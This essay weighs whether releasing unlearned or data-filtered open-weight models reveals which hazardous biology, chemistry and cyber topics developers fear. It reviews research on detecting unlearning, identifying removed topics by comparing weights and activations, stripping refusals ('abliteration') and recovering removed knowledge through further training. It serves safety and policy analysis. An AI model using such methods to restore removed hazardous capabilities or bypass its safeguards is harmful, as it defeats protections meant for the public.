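# Does releasing an unlearned open-weight model advertise which knowledge its developer considers hazardous?

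## The objection and the four claims it depends on

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Before publishing them, some developers remove knowledge that could help a person cause serious harm, mostly in biology, chemistry and computer security. Critics object that adversaries learn from a visible removal which topics a well-informed developer considers dangerous. Defenders reply that those topics are on public lists anyway, and that the original model is often still available to download. No published study appears to measure the whole effect, but there is evidence on separate steps of the argument, so it helps to separate those steps first.

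### Open weights, refusal and removal

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of model release, from systems a company keeps for internal use, through access over the internet, to the full publication of weights, data and code. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse and change the safeguards later. After an open-weight release it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies. The computer scientist Justin Cappos, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares such a model to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". The stakes have risen because open models now perform almost as well as closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best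 closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons.

The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal behavior. Hobbyists call this "abliteration", and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

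Unlearning goes further. It changes a trained model so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer needs a forget set, meaning the documents or questions that define what should go, and usually a retain set of material on which the model should perform as before. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity as their forget set. They write the task as a minimisation:

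forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget set well, the retain loss is high if the model gets worse at everything else, and γ sets the balance between the two. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. RMU, which researchers often use, pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a fixed random pattern, so that the later stages of the network receive no meaningful input. NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model away from them.

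Researchers disagree about how to define unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for a procedure whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, most work on hazardous knowledge is suppression, because it measures only whether the model fails at certain questions. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, use the looser sense that is normal in AI safety, in which the altered system should no longer exhibit the knowledge but should otherwise work as before. The objection concerns unlearning in this looser sense, but the strict definition still matters because an observer may be able to distinguish a model that merely suppresses answers from one that never saw the material.

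A developer can also keep the knowledge out from the start through pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on chosen topics before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters this way, using a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version, they dropped every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents; in another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filters targeted proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous knowledge and stands in for it in tests but is not itself hazardous. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, whereas others have undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. EleutherAI's blog post on the same work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, says that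 a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help even if it never refuses.

Unlearning and filtering are both forms of removal, but the resulting models may look different to an outsider. Unlearning alters a network that once held the knowledge, and the alteration may leave traces. A model trained on filtered data never held the knowledge, but it can still stand out by doing badly on one subject and well on neighbouring ones.

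### Two meanings of "Streisand effect"

In public debate, the Streisand effect is the tendency of suppression to attract attention. It is named after Barbra Streisand, who sued unsuccessfully over a photograph of her house. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) extends the term to any information that spreads widely because of attempts to censor or conceal it, and adds that the effect does not always defeat censorship.

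In unlearning research, "Streisand effect" has a technical meaning. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used it for cases where a poor attempt to make an image classifier forget certain pictures made those pictures more noticeable. In one such attempt, the pictures were given random labels and the network was trained on them again, after which its confidence on them clustered around the level expected from random guessing. A network that had never seen the pictures would not have shown this cluster, so the procedure could give an attacker more information about them than the original network did.

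The same experiments show that a network that fails completely on forgotten data can behave differently from one that never had the data. When the researchers retrained a network without a hundred photographs of one celebrity, it misclassified only 15.3% of them, because it had learned the face from other photographs. When they instead deleted that person from the list of possible answers, the error rose to 100%. Golatkar and colleagues therefore define forgetting as successful when any measurement an attacker makes of the altered weights follows the same distribution as it would for a network that never had the data. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns more generally that large discrepancies between an unlearned model and a retrained one can reveal information about the forgotten samples.

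Unlearning can leave obvious traces in a language model. When Chen and colleagues asked Yi-34B, an open-weight model, a question from the forget set, it answered fluently, but the version they had unlearned with RMU produced broken fragments of words. Even on unrelated questions, where both versions were coherent, a simple classifier trained on labelled outputs from original and unlearned versions could tell them apart with over 90% accuracy. It did better with the model's internal activations than with its text, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read those activations. Developers' own checks may miss such traces because, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out, unlearning is usually tested by a model's outputs and not by the changes in its parameters.

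*BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that sometimes produces non-linguistic output on forgotten topics. It counts this as an advantage, because a plausible wrong answer might mislead a user, while gibberish "transparently signals absent knowledge". For deployment, it suggests converting the gibberish into "I don't know" after the model has produced it. That would work for a hosted service but would do little for an open-weight release, whose users can run the model without the conversion step. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats the same visibility as leakage. It tries to measure it by testing whether an outsider who sees only a model's answers can distinguish questions from the forget set from similar questions about people the model did not encounter in training.

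The technical effect is a property of the model and exists whether or not anyone looks for it. The public effect is people's reaction, which a press release could trigger even if the weights showed no trace of a removal. The objection to unlearned releases draws on both effects, because it requires that outsiders can detect a removal and that adversaries respond to it.

### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, such as the idea that a fission bomb is possible. An attention hazard exists when merely drawing attention to some potent idea or data raises the risk, even though the idea or data are already "known".

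An adversary who wants the most effective way to do harm has to search through countless options, so anything that points to a small, potent subset saves effort. Bostrom gives the example of a society whose public discussion dwells on defence against viral attack, which may suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. He applies the point to secrecy too, since someone who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

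Removing knowledge from a published model fits Bostrom's definition fairly well, because it is an act of concealment that outsiders can examine. The definition shows that the objection is coherent, but evidence is needed to tell whether it is true of any actual release. Bostrom's paper catalogues possible harms, and he says outright that he does not try to determine how common or serious they are.

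### The four claims

The objection succeeds only if all of the following hold:

1. The removal can be noticed.
2. Its topic can be identified.
3. The adversary did not already know that the topic was considered dangerous.
4. Knowing it changes what the adversary does.

An invented example shows how the four claims work together. A seaside town publishes an open-weight model that answers visitors' questions about its forty landmarks. The town has also hidden a treasure-hunt prize at the windmill, and its programmers have made the model unlearn everything about the windmill so that it cannot give hints. Ned, who wants to cheat, asks about each landmark, gets gibberish only about the windmill, and goes straight there. The unlearning has raised his chance of choosing the right place first from one in forty to near certainty.

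Suppose instead that the model is as vague about the windmill as it is about a dozen minor landmarks that were never well documented. Ned notices nothing, and his odds are one in forty again. Or suppose the unlearning has slightly changed the model's style on every subject. Ned can tell that somebody has tampered with the model, but not which landmark was involved, so his odds are still one in forty. If the local newspaper printed the location last week, he can notice the removal and identify its topic but learn nothing new. And if the windmill stays locked until the day of the hunt, Ned may learn the location from the model but be unable to use it.

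The newspaper example also shows that novelty comes in degrees. If the newspaper had named two possible landmarks, the model would have taken Ned from a one-in-two chance to near certainty, a much smaller gain than from one in forty. That remaining gain is the marginal signal, which is what an adversary learns from a release beyond what they could already learn from public sources. Golatkar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forgotten data. Anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes, so their measure counts only the additional information an attacker gets from the weights.

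Ned's case makes the objection look stronger than it is in one respect. In a treasure hunt, the location is the whole secret, whereas a person who learns that developers worry about a hazardous field of science still has nearly all the work ahead.

The claims must also hold for the same adversary. A well-equipped laboratory could probably detect an unlearned topic from the weights alone, but its staff are also the people most likely to know already that the topic is sensitive. A newcomer might not know this, but is less able to find the trace of unlearning or act on it. The objection is most plausible for someone between these two, or when the developer's documentation names the removed topic, since noticing the removal and identifying the topic then take no skill.

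### The argument in print

The objection to visible removal is that it gives away some of the developer's expertise. Sorting dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge takes expertise and money. The makers of WMDP, a public benchmark of proxy questions, reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and evaluations. A developer who does that sorting and then publishes a model with the dangerous knowledge removed has shared some of the expertise irrevocably, in a form anyone can inspect.

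The reply is that most of the sorting of topics by hazard is already public, so the model adds little to it. Where the base model (the model as it was before unlearning) is still available, an adversary can also consult it directly instead of inferring anything from a gap. Bostrom anticipated the first point and called it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no harm, because discussion draws attention to the idea. Defenders of the reply therefore need to show that a topic is already prominent among the people who might misuse it, not just that it appears on some list.

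The objection in this form seems to be mostly an informal argument. Bostrom stated the general principle years before anyone unlearned a language model. Chen and colleagues come closest to the objection in print, warning that knowledge of unlearning traces can "drastically shrink the adversary's search space" among open-weight models. They mean that an adversary can narrow down which models are worth attacking and concentrate on recovering what was removed from those. They do not argue that the adversary learns which topics are worth pursuing. Their main experiments bear on whether a removal can be noticed, and much less on whether an outsider who starts with no candidate topic could identify what was removed. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) raises a narrower concern, acknowledging in its impact statement that diagnostic traces may reveal what a model knows and that safety benchmarks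 may contain labels related to harmful capabilities.

The reply is hardly better documented. O'Brien and colleagues come close to it when they justify publishing their models. They say that they worked only with existing proxy datasets and derivatives of them, that they introduced no new attacks, and that their models are weaker than other open-weight models of the time. These are reasons to think the release adds little to the total risk, but the researchers do not discuss the signal that a removal sends. They were willing to disclose that they had filtered for biological threats, but in the same paragraph they say that "in an abundance of caution" they are not releasing the documents their filter removed. How much a removal reveals may depend a good deal on how much detail is disclosed, since a broad field can be common knowledge when a list of particular documents within it is not.

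## What different combinations of released models reveal

The first two claims of the objection are that an outsider can notice a removal and that they can identify its topic. Whether they can do either depends largely on which other models are available for comparison. In most releases, the developer does one of four things: publishes both the base model and the unlearned model, publishes only the unlearned model, publishes a model trained on filtered data without releasing an unfiltered version, or publishes successive versions of a model with more knowledge removed from the later ones.

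Comparisons also vary in how much detail they reveal. A comparison may reveal only a broad domain, such as biosecurity; a narrow topic within that domain, such as one family of techniques; or the actual facts the developer wanted to withhold.

An outsider who already suspects a topic can also confirm the suspicion by questioning the model about it. Discovering a topic without a prior suspicion is harder, and the objection that removal draws attention to something new depends on such discovery. In the windmill example, Ned could test every landmark because he had a complete list of forty, but nobody has a complete list of dangerous topics in biology. An adversary could work through a public hazard list, but would find no new topics and would learn at most which of the listed ones the developer had acted on.

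### Base model and unlearned model both public

The WMDP Benchmark used RMU to unlearn biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, and released the resulting version. The original Zephyr-7B is also public, so anyone can download both and compare them.

The simplest comparison uses test scores. Chen and colleagues made similar pairs from four models and tested them on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. RMU cut Yi-34B's score on the biosecurity questions from 74.00% to 30.79%, when guessing would give 25%, but its MMLU score fell only from 72.35% to 70.63%. NPO was less precise, cutting the biosecurity score to 32.91% but also the MMLU score to 41.54%. An outsider who ran both tests on the RMU pair would almost certainly recognize the broad domain of the removed knowledge, but would first have to think of running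 a biosecurity test.

The researchers were more interested in whether unlearning can be detected from answers about other subjects. The unlearned Yi-34B, which answered a biosecurity question in fragments, was as fluent as the original on an MMLU question about methods for grouping spatial data and chose the same answer. They then measured the perplexity of 3,000 answers of each kind, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. The two versions' scores differed clearly on WMDP questions but were indistinguishable on MMLU questions.

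To look for subtler differences, they trained their classifier on the two versions' answers, labelled by version, to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. The classifier then labelled answers to new questions, 355 from each of three sources: WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat prompts. Guessing would be right half the time. For the RMU versions, the classifier's accuracy on text alone, rounded to the nearest per cent, was as follows.

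| Model | WMDP questions | MMLU questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

On the forgotten subjects, the classifier was more than 90% accurate for every model. On other subjects, its accuracy ranged from about chance for Zephyr-7B to nearly perfect for Yi-34B. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect, but their four models come from four different families, so size may not be the only reason. NPO left much stronger traces, and accuracy on text was at least 98.87% in every test. When the classifier used internal activations instead of text, its accuracy was above 98% for both methods, even for Zephyr-7B on ordinary chat.

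These figures are for single answers, and anyone with the model can collect thousands. If a classifier is right 65% of the time, as it was for Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary chat, and its mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, but claim 1 looks fairly secure when a version pair is available.

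The classifier does not establish Claim 2, because its only possible outputs are "original" and "unlearned", and the researchers already knew what they had removed. In a further test, they took models they knew to be unlearned and tried to tell whether a given question belonged to the forgotten subject. They used statistics of the model's predictions, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, and classified more than 70% of the questions correctly when half of them were about the forgotten subject. But they needed examples of forgotten questions to calibrate the test, and one of the statistics measures how far the predictions differ from the original model's. The test could help an outsider confirm a topic if the outsider supplies the questions.

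Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compared the weights themselves to find the main directions in which they had changed. They recorded how strongly ordinary user messages activated those directions, then flagged any message whose activation fell outside that normal range. On three unlearned models, including the published version of Zephyr, the method flagged between 36.21% and 95.42% of queries on the erased subjects, depending on the model. This is again confirmation, because the researchers chose the queries.

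The same paper also reports training emphases in popular chat versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented. These included mathematical problem solving, Chinese ideological content, emoji and the writing of prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers could check the OLMo findings against its public training data. However, the developers had added all of these things, which gave the analysis new material to detect. Knowledge that a developer has removed may not be as easy to identify.

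Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, come closest to identifying the topic of hazardous knowledge removed from a model. They used RMU to unlearn WMDP knowledge from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then ran each unlearned model and its original on about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, without using the forget set. Their system, MNEME, breaks the activity of both models into roughly 100,000 components, called features, and estimates which ones differ between the two. Another language model describes the kind of text that activates each feature and shortens the description to a one- or two-word label.

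The researchers compared these labels with the MMLU subjects in which the unlearned models had got worse. Accuracy was 96%, 98% and 92% for the three models, versus 47% for random choice, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%. An outsider who has both versions of a model but not the forget set can therefore find out roughly which academic subjects the removal damaged.

That is still a broad domain. MNEME is a tool for finding side effects, such as a loss of chemistry knowledge after a model unlearns biology, so its output covers related knowledge as well as the knowledge targeted for removal. Individual features can be narrower than a school subject; the researchers mention one for statistical significance rather than statistics in general. But when they ran actual fine-tuning data through the system, only 40% of the features overlapped closely with those they had found from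 general text. They also warn that the method may miss changes in narrow or specialised domains, which general text may represent poorly.

It is harder to say whether a comparison could reveal a narrow topic or the content itself. The three studies above all included models with WMDP knowledge removed, but the most detailed results come from a study that involved no unlearning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that had been given extra training on a narrow subject or task. The training had planted false facts in 20 of them and taught the rest to give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or, in one case, express a love of cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens.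 They translated that average into related words and sample text, then gave these to an AI agent to work out the subject of the extra training. The agent received no hints but could ask both models up to five questions.

A grading model then scored the agent's answer from 1 to 5. For the planted facts, a grade of 2 meant naming the core topic, and higher grades required specific details. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of all the models and at least 4 for 30%. The best agent that could only chat with the models reached those grades for 39% and 1%, even though it could ask fifty questions instead of five. If unlearning left similar traces, someone with no prior suspicion could usually identify the topic from a version pair, and could sometimes recover part of the content.

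Unlearning may not leave strong traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject, the traces weakened considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. Unlearning normally uses a retain set, which might have a similar effect. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and they suspect that the strong traces come from overfitting to very uniform data. A forget set on a single hazardous topic could be that uniform, but this would need testing.

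A pair of model versions can also leak content more directly. Wu and Pang (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that someone with both an original model and one retrained from scratch without certain data can recover patterns from that data. Their examples concerned private information, not hazardous knowledge.

### The reply that the base model is public

Defenders of releasing unlearned models can answer most of the concern about advertising hazardous knowledge by pointing out that, when the base model is also public, an adversary can ask it directly for what the developer removed.

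Releasing an unlearned model alongside its base model adds no hazardous knowledge, because the base model already contains it. But the base model covers thousands of subjects and gives little indication of which ones worry its developer. Comparing the two models does indicate this, which is the kind of pointer Bostrom warned about. Someone who had never considered the removed topic could find it through the comparison and then ask the base model about it.

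So a public base model makes the signal as easy to read as it can be. It also undermines the case for the removal, because the adversary in the objection, someone willing to examine models on their own computer, can download the original. The removal still gives some protection to people who aren't looking for hazardous knowledge. For example, a company that builds a tutoring service on the unlearned version can expect fewer hazardous answers to reach its pupils. Releasing both versions also helps researchers, who need such pairs to study unlearning.

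### Unlearned model alone

If the base model is not public, an outsider cannot compute the difference between it and the unlearned model. They can still compare the unlearned model's performance on one subject with its performance on another, or compare the model with those of other developers.

An outsider may still be able to detect unlearning. Chen and colleagues trained their activation classifier on one model and tested it on the others. Trained on Zephyr-7B, it was right 99.45% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B and 98.89% for Yi-34B, but only 75.03% for Llama-3.1-8B. Trained on Llama-3.1-8B, it did little better than guessing on the other three. An outsider could therefore train a classifier on a public pair of original and unlearned models and apply it to another model, but would not know in advance whether it would work. The test was also somewhat easier than an outsider's task, because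 half of the questions concerned the forgotten subject, and an outsider who did not know the subject would not have those questions. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed models' weights without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and near random for others.

Exam scores may be more useful here than any classifier. All four original models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 2 to 6 points higher on biosecurity than on MMLU. After RMU, they scored 21 to 46 points lower on biosecurity, a gap that looks odd even to someone who has never seen the base model. The cybersecurity scores are harder to interpret because the original models already scored 14 to 25 points lower there than on MMLU, and RMU widened the gap to 30 to 49 points.

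This evidence can only confirm an existing suspicion about a broad domain, because the outsider has to choose what to test. An outsider could discover an unsuspected subject if the model breaks down visibly. If a model answers thousands of questions fluently but produces strings of fragments on one subject, anyone who asks about that subject will notice. People are less likely to come across the breakdown if the subject is narrow, and it may extend beyond what the developer meant to remove. Dull but coherent answers on the forgotten subject would not provide this clue.

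Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) reported in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that a searcher can sometimes reconstruct forgotten prompts from an unlearned model alone, but the candidates came from a pool of retained prompts that the searcher already had.

Unlearning can do more good when the developer releases only the unlearned model, because people can't use the original instead. How much more depends on the unlearning method, since researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with modest further training.

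### Filtered model with no unfiltered sibling

A filtered model should carry no traces of alteration, so an outsider is left with a subject on which it is weak. (O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that differ in their filtering, so theirs are not an example of this case.)

A model may be weak on a subject simply because it is small, or because its training data contained little on the subject for reasons of cost, language or copyright. Even the four unaltered models in Chen and colleagues' study scored anywhere from 64.65% to 80.54% on the biosecurity questions. A low score is more suspicious if the model does well on neighbouring subjects, but it still indicates a broad domain at most, and an outsider cannot be sure that anyone removed anything.

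The outsider might learn more by comparing the filtered model with one from another developer. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Models with different designs store information in different forms, so the researchers trained a separate network to find a common set of features. They reserved some features for the first model and some for the second, and let the two models share the rest.

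The method found differences that the researchers had not specified in advance. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model had features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened or weakened these features, the models' answers generally changed as expected. The method found these differences without a shared base model, and in principle a subject missing from a filtered model could appear as a feature that only the other model has.

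Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test for missing hazardous knowledge, which would be hard to find this way. It would be only one of many differences between two models from different developers. The comparison also used general web text and chat, where a specialised scientific topic might hardly appear. In an artificial test with known answers, the method found more of the real differences than earlier methods did, but it also produced more false alarms. The researchers accept this because an auditor would rather check too many leads than miss one, but an adversary who wants to save effort would waste some on each false alarm.

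### Successive versions

Suppose the seaside town's first model lacks knowledge of the windmill, and next year's model lacks knowledge of both the windmill and the lighthouse. Someone who saw only the second model might think its knowledge was just patchy. Someone who compared the two could pick out the lighthouse and tell that the town's view of it had changed during the year. Readers could make the same comparison between editions of the Smyth Report, the American government's 1945 account of its atomic bomb project.

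The studies above did not test a series of removals of hazardous knowledge, but some of their results are relevant. In their survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe the general risk that people with access to a model before and after unlearning can extract additional information by comparing the two versions. Kassem and colleagues observed that their measurements shifted further as the amount of forgetting increased, so a series of versions might reveal the strengthening of existing removals as well as new ones.

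Minder and colleagues found that a large amount of separate training did not hide the traces of a narrow addition. For some of their models, they replaced the immediate original with an earlier base model, so that the difference included all of the general chat training as well as the narrow addition. The agent's grades were not significantly different. Mixing unrelated material into the narrow training itself did weaken the traces. If removals behave the same way, which nobody has shown, a developer could not hide one just by releasing it together with other improvements.

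Training the later version from scratch on more heavily filtered data would make the comparison harder, but Wu and Pang's result suggests that retraining does not rule out leaks.

The earlier version acts as the base model for whatever the developer removed later. It still holds the knowledge about the lighthouse, and nobody can withdraw it. Topics missing from every version are better protected, because no public version supplies them and comparing versions does not single them out.

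### The four cases side by side

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has measured all four cases on a common scale.

| Public models | What an outsider can compare | Detail the comparison may give | Strength of signal | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and unlearned model | Weights, activations and answers of the two | Broad domain; possibly a narrow topic or some content | Strong | Little, because the base model supplies the knowledge |
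| Unlearned model alone | Its results on different subjects; other developers' models | Broad domain, mostly by confirmation | Moderate, or strong if answers turn to gibberish | Some, if further training does not restore the knowledge |
| Filtered model, no unfiltered sibling | Its results on different subjects; other developers' models | Broad domain at most, with innocent explanations | Weak | The most of the four |
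| Successive versions, later ones with more removed | Each version with the one before | Broad domain of the new removal; possibly a narrow topic; its approximate date | Probably strong for the new removal | Little for the new removal; unchanged for older ones |

The older model that makes the signal strongest also makes the protection weakest, so the objection is less of a dilemma than it first appears. In the first and last cases, the developer would lose little protection by not publishing the unlearned version. A filtered model with no sibling provides the most protection and reveals the least to an outsider. The unlearned model alone is the hard case, because it offers some protection but also gives a signal that depends on how cleanly the unlearning method works.

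### The comparison with software patches

Security patches create a similar problem for software companies. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch, locate the flaw, and attack unpatched machines. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the software analogy to describe how comparison helps defenders. Programmers review the changes between two versions instead of rereading the whole program, and comparing models is meant to let safety researchers do the same.

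Unlearning a topic from a model that is already public differs from patching software in who benefits. A patch protects the people who install it, and they are the ones the flaw endangered. With open-weight models, the adversary chooses which version to run, and the people at risk have no say in it. A patch can also lead an attacker to an exact flaw in a particular program, which may be usable almost at once, while a removal points at most to a subject that the adversary still has to learn and put into practice. Companies publish patches despite what they reveal because most users will update and be safer. A developer who unlearns a topic from an already public model gives away less specific information, but gets hardly any of that benefit.

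## What published descriptions of removed data reveal

If a developer publishes a description of what it removed, claims 1 and 2 hold without anyone having to compare models. Whether an adversary also learns anything new from the description (claim 3) depends largely on how detailed it is. Published descriptions range from a single sentence to a sample of search terms.

### A scale of disclosure

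From least to most revealing, a developer can publish:

1. a statement that it removed something, with no subject given
2. the domain, such as biology
3. a list of topics within the domain
4. the test questions it used to check that the removal worked
5. the keywords it used to find documents
6. the filter itself, meaning the program that decides which documents to remove
7. the removed documents

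The order is only approximate. Suppose the seaside town prints a leaflet about its model. If the town admits only that the model has a gap, Ned's chance of choosing the right landmark stays at one in forty. If it adds that the gap concerns the north shore, which has eight landmarks, his chance rises to one in eight. Ned might identify the landmark from a list of the programmers' search words if it included "sails" and "millstone". But if the words were "door", "stairs" and "ticket", he would learn less from them than from the mention of the north shore.

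A published domain or list of topics can draw an adversary's attention to a subject. Keywords, filters and documents can also help someone who has already chosen the subject to gather material on it, even when the subject is no secret.

### What companies disclose

Large developers disclose very little. O'Brien and colleagues found that several of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. None had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues give OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss as an example. (A model card is the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model.)

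An adversary gains almost nothing from a statement this brief. Even a named domain would add little, because the same companies discuss their worries openly when they release closed models, and anyone who follows the industry already knows that biology is one of them. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

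O'Brien and colleagues attribute the companies' silence about their filtering to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since a company that describes its filtering in detail also has to describe its data. The silence also keeps hazardous topics from being published, but there is no sign that companies chose it for that reason, so it doesn't support the objection.

The law does not require developers to publish much more. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A developer can do this without publishing keywords, a filter or the removed documents. The Act also requires technical documentation of how the developer curated its data, for example by filtering, but this documentation is for regulators, not the public, and the Act exempts many open-source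 models from it.

### Exclusions by type of virus

Developers of biological models are more specific about what they leave out. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Two prominent open-weight examples are ESM3-open, for proteins, and Evo 2, for genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, and that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

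An exclusion of this kind is exact, because biologists classify sequences by species and a reader can look up which ones belong to the excluded group. But it reveals little about which viruses are dangerous, since most viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi are of no interest to anyone planning an attack, and the developer has not indicated which ones it was worried about.

A study by Maiwald and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, examined the effect of excluding wider or narrower groups of viral proteins from training data. The researchers defined six nested groups, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to the proteins of a single virus. They trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch, excluding one of the four widest groups each time, and compared each model with an unfiltered one of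 the same size.

For the 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries, about 42 times as much as the narrowest filter used, which removed 0.11%. The widest filter also raised prediction error on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. Predictions for other proteins stayed almost the same. The developer of a protein model therefore need not accept a weaker safeguard in order to reveal less about what it considers hazardous. However, virologists lose a tool for studying harmless viruses as well as dangerous ones.

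In this study, an outsider who tried to get round a vague description by measuring where the model was weakest would have picked the wrong viruses as the most dangerous. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the largest model's training data. Among the virus families they could measure properly, one accounted for about 77.5% of the resulting loss in language-modelling performance. The unfiltered model had predicted that family best, so there was more performance to lose. Most of the loss fell on viruses that infect humans but that the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern.

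Narrow exclusions are easier to trace. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, the damage was largely confined to those families. A developer who excludes a few chosen families may therefore leave a gap that others can recognise, even without publishing a description of it.

The gap also becomes easier to see as models grow. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments. The score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved equally. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models that found filtering more effective at larger sizes. If that trend continues, claim 1 will become easier to satisfy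 for filtered models, whose signal is currently weak.

### The topics and questions of WMDP

Most published work on removing hazardous knowledge from language models depends on choices Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The current version has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because the questions would be public, the researchers had to decide how much information they could safely include.

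The researchers sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is ordinary science, which a model should keep, and the highest is information that would directly help someone carry out an attack. The questions come from the middle level, and each concerns a precursor, neighbour or component of the most hazardous knowledge. The researchers expected a model that unlearned the middle level to lose much of the top level too. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive material and anything covered by US export controls.

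The biology questions cover six topics, from the history of biological weapons to techniques for working with viruses. Each topic is a field of research with a large literature. Much of the material is easy to find. Li and colleagues say the questions on producing an agent mostly cover what a low-skilled person could obtain through routine online sources.

They also had to decide which topics to name, and here they accept part of the objection, writing that "not all areas of dual-use biology can be publicly listed" in an open benchmark. ("Dual-use" knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications.) After consulting outside biosecurity experts, they chose areas that they thought unlikely to add significant risk if disclosed. They also mention one stage of an attack on which they deliberately added no further questions, which is a small and very general disclosure.

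A model that has unlearned the WMDP topics should reveal little new about what its developer considers hazardous, because specialists selected those topics as safe to name and then published them. But the same specialists believed that other topics would be unsafe to name. A developer who removed one of those could not even list it as a topic without giving something away, and saying nothing would help only if outsiders could not find the gap themselves. The objection is most serious for these unlisted topics, and the published research on WMDP covers little about them. Even for the listed topics, safety is the specialists' judgement, and nobody has tested how adversaries respond to the list.

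Critics could add that a reader who knew every question was close to, or a component of, more dangerous knowledge might try to work out what that knowledge was. Doing so from one of the six broad topics would take considerable expertise, and a person with that expertise would probably know the answer already. The argument is stronger for individual questions, some of which concern particular experimental findings.

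### How well public questions expose a gap

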